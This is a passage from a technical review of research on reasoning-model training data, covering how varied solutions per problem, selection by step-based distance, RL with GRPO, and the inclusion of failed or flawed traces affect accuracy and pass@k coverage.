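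Let solution A have m steps a₁, …, aₘ and solution B at least as many, b₁, …, bₙ. For each step in A, the program finds the closest step anywhere in B, and then it averages these distances:

D(A, B) = (1/m) Σᵢ minⱼ [1 − cos(aᵢ, bⱼ)]

One of their examples is to find the constant term of (x² + 2x + 1)(x² − 3x − 2) + (x² − 2x − 1)(x² + 4x + 3). The first solution is to expand both products, add them, and take the constant term. The second is to multiply only the constants, giving 1 × (−2) + (−1) × 3 = −5, and then check that factoring would not change the result. If the distances from the first solution's three steps to their closest matches were 0.35, 0.20 and 0.23, D would be 0.26.

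Ju and colleagues report a value of 0.259 for this pair, higher than about 87% of the pairs in a sample of 100 problems. The distance between embeddings of the full texts was 0.015, near the middle of the range for that measure, so comparing whole texts would have missed the difference between the two methods.

The program looks for matches to the steps of the shorter solution, so a more detailed account of the same method gets a low score. This rule can also hide a real difference, because D is still zero if B contains every step of A and then solves the problem again by another method.

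Ju and colleagues tested the step-based distance by using it to pick the most different pair of solutions to each of 100 problems. A language model then judged whether the two solutions used different strategies. It judged that they did in 53% of the pairs, compared with 48% when pairs were picked using embeddings of the summaries, 40% using embeddings of the full texts and 27% at random. On 100 other pairs, the model's judgments matched those of human annotators 78% of the time, and it labeled 13 of 50 same-method pairs as different. The step-based distance did better than the alternatives, but nearly half of the pairs it selects may still share a strategy.

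### Sixteen solutions, often one strategy

The problems came from OpenThoughts3, the dataset with 16 solutions per mathematics problem, all from one teacher. Ju and colleagues started with 10,000 problems and removed those with very long solutions, unclear questions or too few finished answers, which left about 1,600 problems with at least 10 solutions each. They had no reference answers, so they checked that each solution reached an answer but not that the answer was right.

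They then asked a language model whether the solutions to each problem contained at least two different strategies. They told it to ignore changes in notation or in the order of calculation, and to treat substitution and elimination as the same approach to a system of equations. For 58% of the problems, it found only one strategy among all the solutions.

The figure is uncertain, partly because the judge's standard depends on its instructions. This judge found two strategies in only 42% of problems, while the judge in the pair test accepted 53% of the pairs selected by step-based distance. The pair-test judge was told to look for differences within a shared general approach, which probably made it more lenient.

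Still, the finding helps to explain why the number of solutions made so little difference in the studies by Du and colleagues and Yu and colleagues. If a teacher solves most problems in one way, further samples change the wording and small details but rarely add a new method. Some problems may also have only one natural method, in which case a single solution leaves out no alternatives.

### Three solutions instead of one

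For the main experiment, Ju and colleagues built three training sets of 300 examples each. For the first, they ranked the problems by how far their most unusual solution was from the rest, took the top 100, and chose three solutions to each that were far apart. The second had one random solution to each of 300 random problems, and the third had three random solutions to each of 100 random problems. They fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on each set for 12 epochs.

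| Test, pass@16 | Base model | One random solution | Three random solutions | Three selected solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 AIME | 27.50% | 30.84% | 33.33% | 35.83% |
| MATH500, level 5 | 75.00% | 77.43% | 77.24% | 79.29% |
| Olympiad Bench | 65.95% | 66.55% | 67.36% | 68.11% |

Training on the selected solutions instead of one random solution per problem raised pass@16 by 4.99, 1.86 and 1.56 points on the three benchmarks, an average of 2.80. Single-attempt accuracy stayed the same on the AIME, rose by 3.35 points on MATH500 and fell by half a point on Olympiad Bench.

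Training on three random solutions per problem did no better than training on one on MATH500. It did better on the AIME and Olympiad Bench, and the average gain over all three tests was about one point. However, single-attempt accuracy fell from 14.17% to 9.17% on the AIME and from 42.43% to 40.13% on Olympiad Bench. The number of solutions alone therefore explains at most a minority of the 2.80 points.

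Using all 16 solutions gave no clear advantage either. Ju and colleagues trained a model for one epoch on every solution to 225 problems (3,600 examples), so that it received the same number of updates as the other models. Its pass@16 averaged 58.3% over the three tests, the same as with one solution per problem. The model had little opportunity to memorise one solution to a problem, because it saw 16 and each only once, so reducing memorisation was not enough by itself to raise coverage here.

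Three solutions per problem appeared to work best. With the total number of solutions held at 300, pass@16 on MATH500 was 77.99% for two selected solutions per problem, 79.29% for three, 79.10% for four and 78.54% for five. The decline beyond three may occur because more solutions per problem mean fewer problems, but the differences are too small to establish which number is best.

### The choice of problems mattered more

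The selected dataset differed from the random one in both its problems and its solutions. Ju and colleagues tested the effects of problems and solutions separately on MATH500, always using 100 training problems with three solutions each, and averaged the scores over four runs. MATH500 has 134 level 5 problems, so each level 5 score corresponds to a number of successes out of 536 attempts.

| Problems | Solutions | Pass@16 | Successes out of 536 |
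|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Random | 77.24% | 414 |
| Random | Selected | 77.43% | 415 |
| Selected | Random | 78.36% | 420 |
| Selected | Selected | 79.29% | 425 |

Selecting only the solutions added one success in four runs, selecting only the problems added six, and selecting both added eleven. This ordering makes sense if most random problems have solutions with only one strategy, because the program then has no second strategy to select. Picking distant solutions may become worthwhile once the problems have solutions with different strategies.

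Selecting problems that a teacher solves in several ways may also help because those problems are richer or harder than average, and so teach more even with one solution. Ju and colleagues did not train a model on one solution to each of their selected problems, or on the 300 highest-ranked problems with one solution each. Without such a control, we can't tell how much of the gain required several solutions.

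The models' output gives little evidence that they learned a wider range of methods. Ju and colleagues measured the distance between correct solutions to the same test problem, using the same measure that had selected the training data. On problems that a model solved in 2 to 12 of 16 attempts, the average distance was 0.158 after training on selected solutions and 0.152 after training on one random solution. On easier problems, training on selected solutions gave the lower average, 0.126 against 0.133. They interpret this as the model exploring when a problem is hard and settling on one answer when it is easy. But the differences are small, so the gain in pass@16 could have another source.

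### How far the small tests can be trusted

Ten more successes over four runs of MATH500 amount to two or three more problems solved per run. On the AIME, the largest gain in the main experiment was 4.99 points, or about one and a half problems out of 30. Repeating the runs reduces the effect of luck in sampling answers, but it does not show how much the result would change with a different random draw of 100 or 300 training problems.

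The selected data also gave higher pass@16 than one random solution per problem on all three tests with two other models, by an average of 2.8 points with a three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and 1.9 points with Llama-3.1-8B. In a further test with mixed mathematics and coding examples, pass@16 on the programming benchmark HumanEval was 87.2%, compared with 80.7% for one random solution. Repetition across models makes chance a less likely explanation, so the advantage is probably real, but none of these comparisons separates the effect of the problems from that of the solutions.

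A larger version of the experiment, with 3,000 examples and one epoch of training, gave an average gain of 2.6 points, almost as large as the gain after 12 epochs on 300 examples. If several solutions helped mainly by stopping the model from memorising one choice per problem, the advantage should have been much smaller after a single epoch. The baseline in this version needed 3,000 different problems, but the screened pool had only about 1,600, so many must have come from outside it. The paper does not explain whether those problems passed the same screening.

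Nguyen and colleagues, using prose and code, and Fithian and colleagues, using deliberately different programs, found larger effects with solutions that plainly differed. The smaller gain that Ju and colleagues found does not contradict those results, because they could choose only among one teacher's usual solutions and measured coverage at only 16 attempts. Their result suggests that a dataset builder who wants different methods may have to ask for them when generating the data, because the usual solutions may not differ enough to select them afterwards.

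### Several best moves in a board game

In a simple board game, a program can list every best move in a position, so nobody has to judge whether two solutions differ. *When Reasoning Narrows the Move* uses this in tic-tac-toe and three variants on larger or three-dimensional boards. The researchers collected positions from random play, found the best moves with a solver, and gave each position as many training examples as it had best moves.

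For a position with three best moves, one version of the dataset repeated one of those moves three times, and the other showed each move once. Both versions had the same positions and the same number of examples, so neither extra data nor a different choice of problems could explain a difference in results. This is close to the stricter comparison that the prose-and-code experiment lacked.

They measured the variety of a model's moves by their entropy, which is 0 bits if the model always makes the same move in a position and 1 bit if it makes two moves equally often. Some loss of entropy is unavoidable as a player improves, because it has to stop making bad moves. To allow for this, the researchers worked out the highest entropy possible at each level of accuracy. If a position has n legal moves, k of them best, and the player makes a best move with probability p, the ceiling is

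H = h(p) + p log₂ k + (1 − p) log₂(n − k)

where h(p) is the entropy of a choice between two options with probabilities p and 1 − p. With seven legal moves, three of them best, a player who is right 90% of the time can still have an entropy of about 2.1 bits.

Models trained on one best move per position fell well below the ceiling, often within the first few epochs, and those that wrote out their reasoning ended with almost no variety. Models trained on all the best moves stayed closer to the ceiling. When they wrote out their reasoning, they were about as accurate as the single-move models on the training positions and remained competitive on new ones. Without written reasoning, training on all the best moves often lowered accuracy.

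According to the paper, the reasoning in the training data assessed every legal move and ended by listing all the best ones. The single-move models still ended up choosing only one of them. Listing the alternatives was apparently not enough to keep the models using them when the recorded choice never varied.

That choice may have been easier to learn than those in a typical reasoning dataset. The researchers always recorded the first best move the solver returned. If the solver considers moves in a fixed order, a model could learn that order instead of memorising individual positions, and apply it to new ones. The loss of variety would then come from a consistent preference in the data, as it would in a dataset whose solutions nearly always use equations.

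The game result shows that training on several solutions per problem can preserve variety when the amount of data stays the same. It does not show a gain in coverage, because all best moves are equally good, so a player loses nothing by always picking the same one.

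## Does the choice of solutions matter for later reinforcement learning?

Variety lost in SFT may matter most during RL, because RL has nothing to reinforce if every attempt at a problem uses the same approach and fails. But a long RL run might even out the differences between starting models, in which case the choice of SFT solutions would hardly matter.

### When a group of attempts teaches nothing

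GRPO, the RL algorithm in most of these experiments, samples a group of G attempts at a problem. Each attempt gets a reward r of 1 if its answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. The algorithm then computes the attempt's advantage,

A = (r − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative advantage less likely. If all G attempts succeed, or all fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. For a model that solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance of a mixed group, with both successes and failures, is

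1 − pᴳ − (1 − p)ᴳ

The two models described earlier, at a fork with one right branch, both had an average accuracy of 50%. With G = 8, the model that takes each branch half the time gets a mixed group on 1 − 0.5⁸ − 0.5⁸, or 99%, of problems. The model that puts 99% of its probability on one arbitrary branch gets a mixed group on only about 8% of problems. If it put 90% on that branch instead, it would get a mixed group on 57% of problems.

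A group of attempts needs only one success to be useful. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that the size of the training step on a problem with k correct attempts out of G is proportional to √(k(G − k))/G. This factor is 0.33 for one success in eight and 0.50 for an even split, so a single success in eight gives about two-thirds of the maximum step size, other things being equal.

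However, the number of mixed groups also rises when a model starts to fail at problems it used to solve reliably, and RL can then do little more than restore that reliability. The increase is useful when it comes from the model starting to solve problems on which all its attempts used to fail.

### A fingerprint of the route

Zhang, Wu and Li (2026) ran the most extensive test of whether the choice of SFT solutions affects the results of RL in *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization*. They used fixed rules instead of a language model to measure how much solutions differ, because the method had to work on millions of them.

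Their program cuts a solution into steps at blank lines, sentence boundaries and linking words, and labels each step based on its wording. For the public datasets it uses ten labels, such as setup, computation, verification and backtracking. It counts how often each label occurs and how often one follows another. It also builds a tree in which an exploration step opens a branch and a backtracking step returns to an earlier point. The counts and the tree's measurements form a list of numbers that serves as a fingerprint of the solution's route. The distance between two fingerprints estimates how much the routes differ.

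The fingerprint captures the kinds of steps in a solution better than it captures the mathematics. The program might label both correct solutions to the rabbit problem as a setup, some computations and a conclusion, and so treat them as nearly the same. It would treat a solution that uses equations but includes a false start and a final check as less similar, even though the method is still to use equations.

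Zhang, Wu and Li then selected two sets of equal size from the same pool of solutions. For the diverse set, they grouped the fingerprints into clusters and gave each cluster a share of the set proportional to its size. Within each cluster, they repeatedly added the solution furthest from those already chosen. For the similar set, they took the solutions closest to the average fingerprint. They trained one copy of a model on each set, then applied the same RL to both copies.

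In two such sets of 50,000 puzzle solutions, the distance between solutions to the same problem was 2.3 times larger in the diverse set than in the similar set, but the number of reasoning patterns per problem was almost the same (32 and 31). The similar set had more problems with at least two solutions (10,482 against 5,910). The experiment therefore tests whether solutions to the same problem should be arranged differently from one another, not whether each problem should have several solutions.

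### The same RL from two starting points

The main results come from RLVE, a collection of puzzle generators with adjustable difficulty and automatic checkers. Zhang, Wu and Li fine-tuned the seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on solutions from 64 generators and then ran RL on 384 generators. On 321 types of puzzle that appeared in RL but not in fine-tuning, pass@8 was 16.9 points higher after training on the diverse set.

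With eight attempts at each test puzzle, the diverse model solved about 2,300 puzzles and the similar model about 1,220. The diverse model solved 1,133 that the similar model missed, while the similar model solved 53 that the diverse model missed. The diverse model also solved more of the puzzles that were harder than any in SFT or RL.

These counts are too lopsided to be the result of luck in sampling attempts, but the choice of problems might explain some of the difference. The selection had no quota for each type of puzzle, so taking solutions from the centre of the pool may have left the similar set with fewer types of puzzle as well as more uniform reasoning.

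A separate experiment did include the same number of solutions from each subject area, and used only solutions written by one model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking. Models trained on the diverse sets again did better after RL, with average pass@8 on ten mathematics competitions 3.4 to 6.2 points higher across sets of 10,000, 25,000 and 50,000 solutions. Choosing among solutions can therefore help even when they all come from one teacher model.

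To look for the mechanism, Zhang, Wu and Li sampled eight attempts at each of 64 mathematics problems from another pair of Olmo 3 models, after SFT but before RL. The diverse model had mixed outcomes on 35 problems (54.7%) and the similar model on 30 (46.9%), although the diverse model's average accuracy was slightly lower. The model both were trained from had mixed outcomes on 33 (51.6%). These counts differ by at most five problems, so this is weak evidence.

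The two puzzle models showed the same difference before RL, and the diverse one also had fewer puzzles on which every attempt failed. This is the useful kind of change, but it means the diverse model already had higher coverage when RL began. Zhang, Wu and Li acknowledge that a lead after RL does not show that the model gained more from RL. They suggest giving both models the same number of problems with mixed outcomes during RL, to test whether those problems cause the advantage.

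### Against random selection

The comparison with the similar set exaggerates the practical benefit, because no one building a dataset would deliberately choose the most typical solutions. Random selection is a fairer baseline. Zhang, Wu and Li selected 100,000 solutions from each of three public collections (OpenThoughts3, INTELLECT-3 and Nemotron-Cascade 2), fine-tuned Olmo 3 on them and ran 64 steps of RL.

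Their selection gave a higher average score than random selection on all three collections, at both pass@1 and pass@8. It also outperformed as many as four other selection methods on each collection, including ones based on embeddings and shared words. Across all these comparisons, the relative gains ranged from 1.2% to 10.8%. If the other method scored 50%, the gain would be 0.6 to 5.4 percentage points.

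After 8 or 16 steps of RL, the diverse sets led the similar sets from the same collections by 4.9 to 18.5 points of average accuracy in mathematics. Much of this gap therefore probably comes from the harm done by a concentrated set. The diverse sets did not give better results on every task. With solutions from INTELLECT-3, coverage on a set of logic puzzles with four attempts each was 1.75% for the diverse set and 6.00% for the similar set.

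Nearly all of these results come from one training run per condition, so they don't show how much the scores would change if the same training were repeated. The scores moved in the same direction across three collections, which is more persuasive than the size of any single gain. Even a small gain may be worthwhile, because selecting from a pool of 2.1 million solutions took about three hours on one ordinary processor node.

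Zhang, Wu and Li also tested whether solutions from more teachers helped. In one comparison, every training puzzle had twelve solutions, either from twelve teachers or all from one. After RL, a small Qwen3 model solved 44 of 125 test puzzles with twelve teachers and 35 with one, given 64 attempts at each puzzle.

Adding teachers changes the quality and style of the solutions as well as their variety. In another comparison, using twelve teachers instead of one raised pass@1 on MATH-500, a set of 500 MATH problems, from 34% to 65%, but raised pass@64 only from 81% to 83%. Such a large increase in single-attempt accuracy suggests that the extra teachers added something besides variety, such as solutions that were easier to learn from.

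### Three solutions per problem, followed by RL

Ju and colleagues applied RL to two of the models described earlier, using AIME problems from 1983 to 2023. One model had trained on 100 problems with three solutions each, chosen using their step-based distance, and the other on 300 problems with one random solution each. The table gives the first model's lead in percentage points.

| Test | Pass@1 before RL | Pass@1 after RL | Pass@16 before RL | Pass@16 after RL |
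|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 AIME | 0 | 1.67 | 4.99 | 4.17 |
| MATH500, level 5 | 3.35 | 4.47 | 1.86 | 2.99 |
| Olympiad Bench | −0.5 | 1.78 | 1.56 | 1.63 |

The average lead at pass@16 barely changed (2.8 to 2.9 points) because RL raised pass@16 by about two points in both models. The average lead at pass@1 grew from about 1 point to 2.6. This could happen if the first model could solve more problems some of the time after SFT, and RL then taught it to solve them more reliably.

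The two models had trained on different problems, though, so the results after RL do not show how much of the lead came from the choice of solutions.

### Several approaches from the model itself

*Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models*, by RRV, Dineen and colleagues, tests the effect of the number of approaches per problem more directly. They had a three-billion-parameter Llama model solve the GSM8K training problems using strategies from George Pólya's book *How to Solve It*, such as working backwards or splitting a problem into simpler ones. For each problem and strategy, they sampled 128 solutions and discarded those with wrong answers. A second model then picked the remaining solution that best followed the strategy.

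They fine-tuned the original model on different numbers of approaches per problem, then ran the same RL with groups of 16 attempts. The table shows average pass@64 on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Approaches per problem | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| None (RL only) | 46.3% | 44.2% |
| 2 | 47.4% | 43.0% |
| 4 | 47.0% | 44.0% |
| 8 | 46.8% | 44.1% |
| 16 | 47.7% | 48.1% |
| 32 | 48.0% | 45.2% |
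| 64 | 48.2% | 47.6% |

RL alone raised pass@1 from 11.1% to 16.9% but lowered pass@64. Training first on two, four or eight approaches didn't prevent that drop, but training on 16 did. RRV and colleagues suggest that 16 worked best because a group of 16 attempts could include most of the approaches. When they used groups of eight with a larger Qwen model, eight approaches did best on three of four benchmarks.

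Their explanation does not account for why 64 approaches gave a better result than 32. They repeated the sampling of test answers three times, but this does not measure chance variation in training, which could explain some of the ups and downs in the table.

RRV and colleagues also compared training on 16 approaches to each of 463 problems with training on one solution to each of 7,408 problems, so both sets had the same number of examples. After RL, the model trained on 16 approaches per problem had higher pass@k at every k, with an average relative gain of about 7%. The single solutions were the model's ordinary output, generated without the strategy prompts, so something other than their lack of variety may have contributed to the gap. When the model was trained on varied approaches that ended in wrong answers, it did worse after RL than with no fine-tuning.

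Smaller changes to the solutions seem to help less. In *Diverse Reasoning Paths Matter*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) rewrote human solutions to GSM8K problems using rules of algebra, such as replacing a(b + c) with ab + ac, to produce up to five versions per problem. After RL, two Qwen models trained on the rewritten solutions scored less than 0.1 points higher than those trained on the human solutions, a difference of about one test question.

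A Llama model's accuracy rose from 72.5% to 76.4%, but it reached 75.2% with solutions that a language model had only paraphrased, so most of the gain did not require different calculations. These scores don't show how coverage changed.

The SFT loss can also affect the results of RL. *PriFT* (2026) compared several SFT methods on a small Qwen mathematics model, with the same RL after each. Its own method, which uses the pretrained model to guide SFT, reached 67.2% pass@16 after RL, 5.7 points above the best alternative.

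### Whether RL can restore variety by itself

Further RL can make up for lower starting accuracy. In their work on AceReason-Nemotron, Liu and colleagues applied RL to models trained on two of their seven SFT datasets, and the gap between the models on the 2024 AIME shrank from 6.6 points to 1.6. Zhang, Wu and Li used at most 75 steps of RL when they compared diverse and similar sets, so the gaps they found might also shrink with longer training.

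Restoring variety is harder, because GRPO gives every correct attempt in a group the same advantage, whichever method it uses. If equations and the supposition both solve the rabbit problem, the reward does not encourage the model to return to the one it has stopped using. RL can favour a neglected method on problems where the usual one fails, but only if the model still uses it sometimes.

The mathematics in the study by RRV and colleagues helps to show how much a rare attempt can do. Suppose the model chooses between two continuations and gives the one it samples a probability of q. Their general formula then says that one training step changes that probability by approximately

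2q(1 − q)² × learning rate × advantage

The first part of this expression, 2q(1 − q)², is 0.25 when the two continuations are equally likely. When one has 99% of the probability, it is 0.0002 for that continuation and 0.02 for the 1% alternative. Rewarding the rare continuation therefore moves the model about a hundred times as much as rewarding the common one, but only about 8% of groups of eight attempts include the rare one.

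In practice, coverage often falls during RL, as it did when RRV and colleagues used RL alone. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports one run with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in which pass@1 rose by 2.1 points while pass@64 fell from 66.7% to 63.3%. Higher accuracy may not require this loss. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) describes a hybrid that uses the RL model's choices at only a small share of tokens. The hybrid's pass@1 was 19.0%, compared with 19.8% for the RL model, but its pass@256 was higher.

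Competitive programming is a counterexample. In *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026), a model trained with RL still did substantially better than its SFT starting point when both had 256 attempts per problem. The paper suggests that programming problems allow more kinds of solution and that running the code gives RL a stronger signal.

The RL method also affects how varied a model's solutions are. *EliteReplay* (2026) found that RL methods with nearly the same pass@128 could differ substantially in how many distinct correct strategies they produced.

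Researchers can also prompt the model for other methods during RL. In *ROAM-GRPO*, when the model already solved a problem consistently, Duan and Thomson (2026) showed it one of its own solutions and asked for a genuinely different one. They used a larger model to judge whether the new solution was sound and distinct, then trained the original model on both an old solution and the new one.

With a two-billion-parameter Qwen model, this produced on average 0.25 more distinct correct methods per problem than ordinary GRPO on hard MATH problems. But accuracy was much lower, with pass@1 at 55.5%, compared with 69.7% for GRPO at the same point in training. The best pass@16 was also slightly lower, at 89.8% compared with 91.0%.

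On harder problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad questions, Duan and Thomson got a better result by training with ordinary GRPO first and adding the requests for new methods later. The best pass@16 was 46.0%, compared with 41.3% for GRPO throughout. But the scores fluctuated between checkpoints, and choosing the best checkpoint by its test score makes the gain look more dependable than it was.

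## Would keeping failed attempts help?

RL can use a failed attempt by training the model to make it less likely. SFT only trains the model to imitate examples, so dataset builders must either present a failed attempt as a solution or leave it out. A correctness filter leaves it out, as it did with the attempt that gave 14 in the rabbit example.

Dataset builders can keep a failed attempt within a trace that later reaches the right answer, or keep a whole trace that ends in a wrong answer. Researchers have tried both, mostly to raise accuracy.

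### Learning from the whole search

Before reasoning models wrote their own long traces, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues asked in *Stream of Search (SoS)* (2024) whether a model learns more from clean solutions or from messy searches. They used Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target.

*A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) works through a small case in which the player must reach 10 using the numbers 2, 3 and 5 once each. A search program starts with 2 × 5 = 10, but it still has to use the 3, which gives 13 or 7. It goes back and tries 2 × 3 = 6, which leads to 11 or 1. It then finds 2 + 3 = 5 and 5 + 5 = 10. A clean solution contains only those last two sums, while a stream of search contains every step and marks each dead end as "No Solution".

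Gandhi and colleagues ran 12 search strategies on 500,000 problems with four numbers each. They trained a model of 250 million parameters from scratch on the written-out searches, including the 43% that failed to reach the target, and a second model on a clean solution to every problem. On new problems, the search model solved 51.3% and the clean-solution model 25.7%, although the search model had seen about 285,000 correct solutions and the other had seen 500,000. After further training that rewarded correct answers, versions of the search model also solved about 36% of a sample of training problems on which the original searches had failed.

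Lehnert and colleagues built a similar model, Searchformer, in the same year. They trained it on the steps of A*, a standard search algorithm, aiming to imitate A* and then make it more efficient.

The comparison on Countdown favours the search model, which can test many combinations in one attempt while the clean-solution model gets a single guess. Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025), in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, therefore gave both models the same amount of computing at test time. The search model wrote one long attempt. The clean-solution model made many short ones and got credit if any was correct, so its score is a pass@k. The search model did better on hard Sudoku puzzles but worse on Countdown.

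On Countdown, the clean-solution model solved most problems within ten attempts. The search model had learned to follow the program that produced its training data, including the program's inefficient search order. Training on a mixture of 32 search strategies helped the search model, but it still did not overtake the clean-solution model. A model trained only on successful paths can therefore vary its attempts enough to beat one also trained on dead ends, at least when a checker can pick out the right answer.

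### Variety within an attempt and between attempts

Current reasoning models write many dead ends without a search program. Yu and colleagues compared three sets of mathematics traces. Traces from a Qwen3 model in its "thinking" mode averaged 9,062 tokens and were full of words like "wait" and "alternatively". Traces from the same model with that mode off averaged 1,337 tokens, and ordinary written solutions averaged 426. Datasets built from thinking-mode traces so contain many failed attempts that the model recovered from, even after filtering for correctness.

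But a trace can include several dead ends and still be the only trace for its problem. Suppose that in the only recorded solution to the rabbit problem, the solver divides 56 by 4, gets 14 rabbits, notices that 14 rabbits and 6 chickens would have 68 legs, and switches to equations. A model trained on this trace may learn to check an answer and switch methods. It may also learn to try division and then equations on every attempt, and never to start by assuming that all the animals are chickens.

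Trying several methods within an attempt helps with different problems than varying the method between attempts. For example, one model might always try method A and then method B, while another picks A, B or C at random and doesn't switch. If only B works, the first model succeeds on every attempt and the second on one in three. If only C works, the first model never succeeds, while the second has a 96% chance of at least one success in eight attempts.

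Nguyen and colleagues distinguish their work from Stream of Search and Searchformer, which tested whether a model can recover from a wrong step. They ask instead why repeated attempts at a problem look so alike. In Stream of Search, Gandhi and colleagues trained on one search per problem and scored one search per test problem, so their result is weak evidence about coverage.

A dead end supplies part of the missing reason at a decision point, because it shows why the writer gave up on one branch. But it comes after the choice, whereas the rationales that Nguyen and colleagues added to their graph puzzle named the right branch in advance.

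Qin and colleagues also applied RL to both kinds of model. The search model improved at every computing budget. The clean-solution model improved on single attempts but showed coverage shrinkage, becoming less effective when it made many attempts. The search model was scored on single attempts of increasing length, so we can't tell whether its repeated attempts would have differed from one another. The results therefore don't establish that training on dead ends protects a model from coverage shrinkage during RL.

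More dead ends in the training data do not always improve accuracy. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* reports an experiment on DeepSeek-R1 traces for about 500,000 problems, all with correct answers. The researchers ranked the traces by the share of steps containing words such as "perhaps" or "alternatively". Removing the fifth with the highest share raised the average accuracy of an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 57.4% to 59.4%, while removing the fifth with the lowest share lowered it to 56.4%. The researchers attribute this to models learning DeepSeek-R1's habit of abandoning ideas half-explored.

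### Training on attempts that never recovered

A correctness filter still removes attempts that end in a wrong answer. To test how useful these attempts are for training, Yu and colleagues had a small Qwen3 model make 16 attempts at each of 3,000 mathematics problems, which produced 22,222 correct traces and 25,778 incorrect ones. They then trained four models on each set separately. Across two loss functions, models trained on the incorrect traces reached 97.7% of the accuracy of those trained on the correct ones.

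The table shows the results with the ordinary cross-entropy loss, averaged over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Accuracy, correct traces | Accuracy, incorrect traces | Pass@16 before training | Pass@16, correct traces | Pass@16, incorrect traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 26.5% | 25.9% | 50.5% | 57.5% | 56.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.8% | 43.2% | 62.8% | 69.6% | 69.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.2% | 38.0% | 56.3% | 68.1% | 67.2% |
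| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.2% | 26.7% | 49.3% | 60.7% | 59.8% |

The difference is small partly because many of the incorrect traces were nearly right. For example, almost all of the reasoning is worth imitating in a trace that multiplies 8/4 × 12/8 × … × 2008/2004. It correctly cancels nearly everything, but starts counting at 2 instead of 1 and gets 503/2 instead of 502.

The models did not simply memorise the wrong answers either. Qwen3-4B solved about 13% of the 3,000 training problems before training, 34.6% after training on the incorrect traces, and 36.4% after training on the correct ones. Yu and colleagues conclude that such training mainly teaches a model how to organise its reasoning, and that a trace can demonstrate this even if its answer is wrong.

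Pass@16 was also nearly the same for the two sets. With cross-entropy, models trained on the correct traces scored 0.1 to 1.4 points higher. With the other loss function, three of the four models scored slightly higher when trained on the incorrect traces. The incorrect traces therefore neither harmed coverage at 16 attempts much nor improved it. Both sets came from one teacher and probably reflect the same habits, so the incorrect traces may have contained few methods that the correct ones lacked.

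This experiment replaced successes with failures, but a dataset builder would normally add failures to the successes. Yu and colleagues tried adding them with Qwen3-1.7B. When they added five times as many incorrect traces to a set of 512 correct ones, accuracy rose from 20.4% to 26.4%. The gain was smaller when they started with more correct traces. The mixture had six times as many traces, so the model also received far more training. The result therefore supports using failures when correct traces are scarce, but it doesn't show that a model can learn something from failures that it can't learn from successes. Yu and colleagues did not report pass@16 for the mixtures.

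### What else the filter removes

When a dataset has one trace per problem, removing a wrong trace also removes the problem. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Hint Tuning* that this discards the most useful examples. Their method teaches reasoning models to write less. They had a reasoning model answer the 1,000 s1K questions again, then shortened each trace to the part another model needed to reach the right answer, keeping the whole trace if no shorter part was enough.

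Of the 1,000 traces, 421 were correct. A model trained on all of them scored 50.0% on the 2025 AIME and 53.3% on HMMT, another competition, compared with 43.3% and 33.3% for a model trained on only the correct ones. Trace length varied more in the full set, with a standard deviation of about 36,300 tokens, compared with 8,300 in the correct set. Fan and colleagues infer that filtering for correctness mostly removes long, exploratory traces on hard problems.

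The scores are weak evidence for this. The filtered set was less than half the size of the full one, and each test has 30 problems, so the gaps amount to two problems on one test and six on the other. In the paper's main results, where scores are averaged over 16 attempts per problem, the full method scored 32.7% on HMMT with what appears to be the same model, which would put it level with the filtered set.

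The explanation is plausible, and the experiment with DeepSeek-R1 traces gives it some support. Removing the longest fifth of those traces lowered the Qwen3 model's average accuracy from 57.4% to 54.5%, even though every trace in the set was correct. Long traces seem worth keeping, and a filter that removes them because they more often end in a wrong answer may do harm.

The filter could also make a dataset's methods less varied. Suppose a teacher uses equations in 80% of its attempts at problems like the one about rabbits and gets 90% of those right. It uses the supposition in the other 20% and gets only 45% of those right. Out of every 100 attempts, the filter keeps 72 that use equations and 9 that use the supposition, so the supposition's share falls from 20% to 11%. If the builders then keep one trace per problem, most problems will have no example of the supposition. Keeping an attempt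 that used the supposition but contained a subtraction mistake would preserve an example of the method.

None of these studies tested whether this happens or whether keeping the failures would prevent it, and none measured coverage after adding failed attempts to a fixed set of correct ones. A failed attempt could help coverage if it used a different method that would have worked without a mistake in carrying it out. An attempt that used the same method as the correct trace would add no variety, and one whose method could never have worked would add only useless variety.

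### When the reasoning itself is wrong

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their results apply mainly to traces with small mistakes. To test more serious mistakes, Chandra and colleagues asked a larger model to write completely flawed solutions to MATH problems, with invented formulas and false lemmas. They mixed these solutions in different proportions with traces that had correct answers, then trained a two-billion-parameter Gemma model on each mixture.

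| Share of completely flawed traces | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
| 0% | 23% |
| 25% | 18% |
| 50% | 14% |
| 75% | 12% |
| 100% | 8% |

The model scored 12% before any training, so training on flawed traces alone made it worse. When trained on ordinary wrong attempts, which the larger model had made while trying to solve the problems, it scored 19%.

How much a wrong attempt helps also depends on the task. On GSM8K, training on traces with wrong answers worked slightly better than training on traces with correct answers. On Countdown, three models scored between 34% and 38% after training on correct traces, but only 16% to 21% after training on wrong ones. A wrong mathematics solution can be sound up to one slip near the end, but a wrong Countdown trace never shows the exact sequence of operations the task requires. RL may not repair the damage from training on wrong traces, as RRV and colleagues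 found with varied approaches that ended in wrong answers.

Filtering for correct answers removes only some bad reasoning. Chandra and colleagues read ten traces with correct answers from a Gemma model and found four fundamentally flawed. In one, the model had to count the ways of choosing four courses under certain rules. It confused its cases and added 3 + 3 + 3, which happens to give the right answer, 9.

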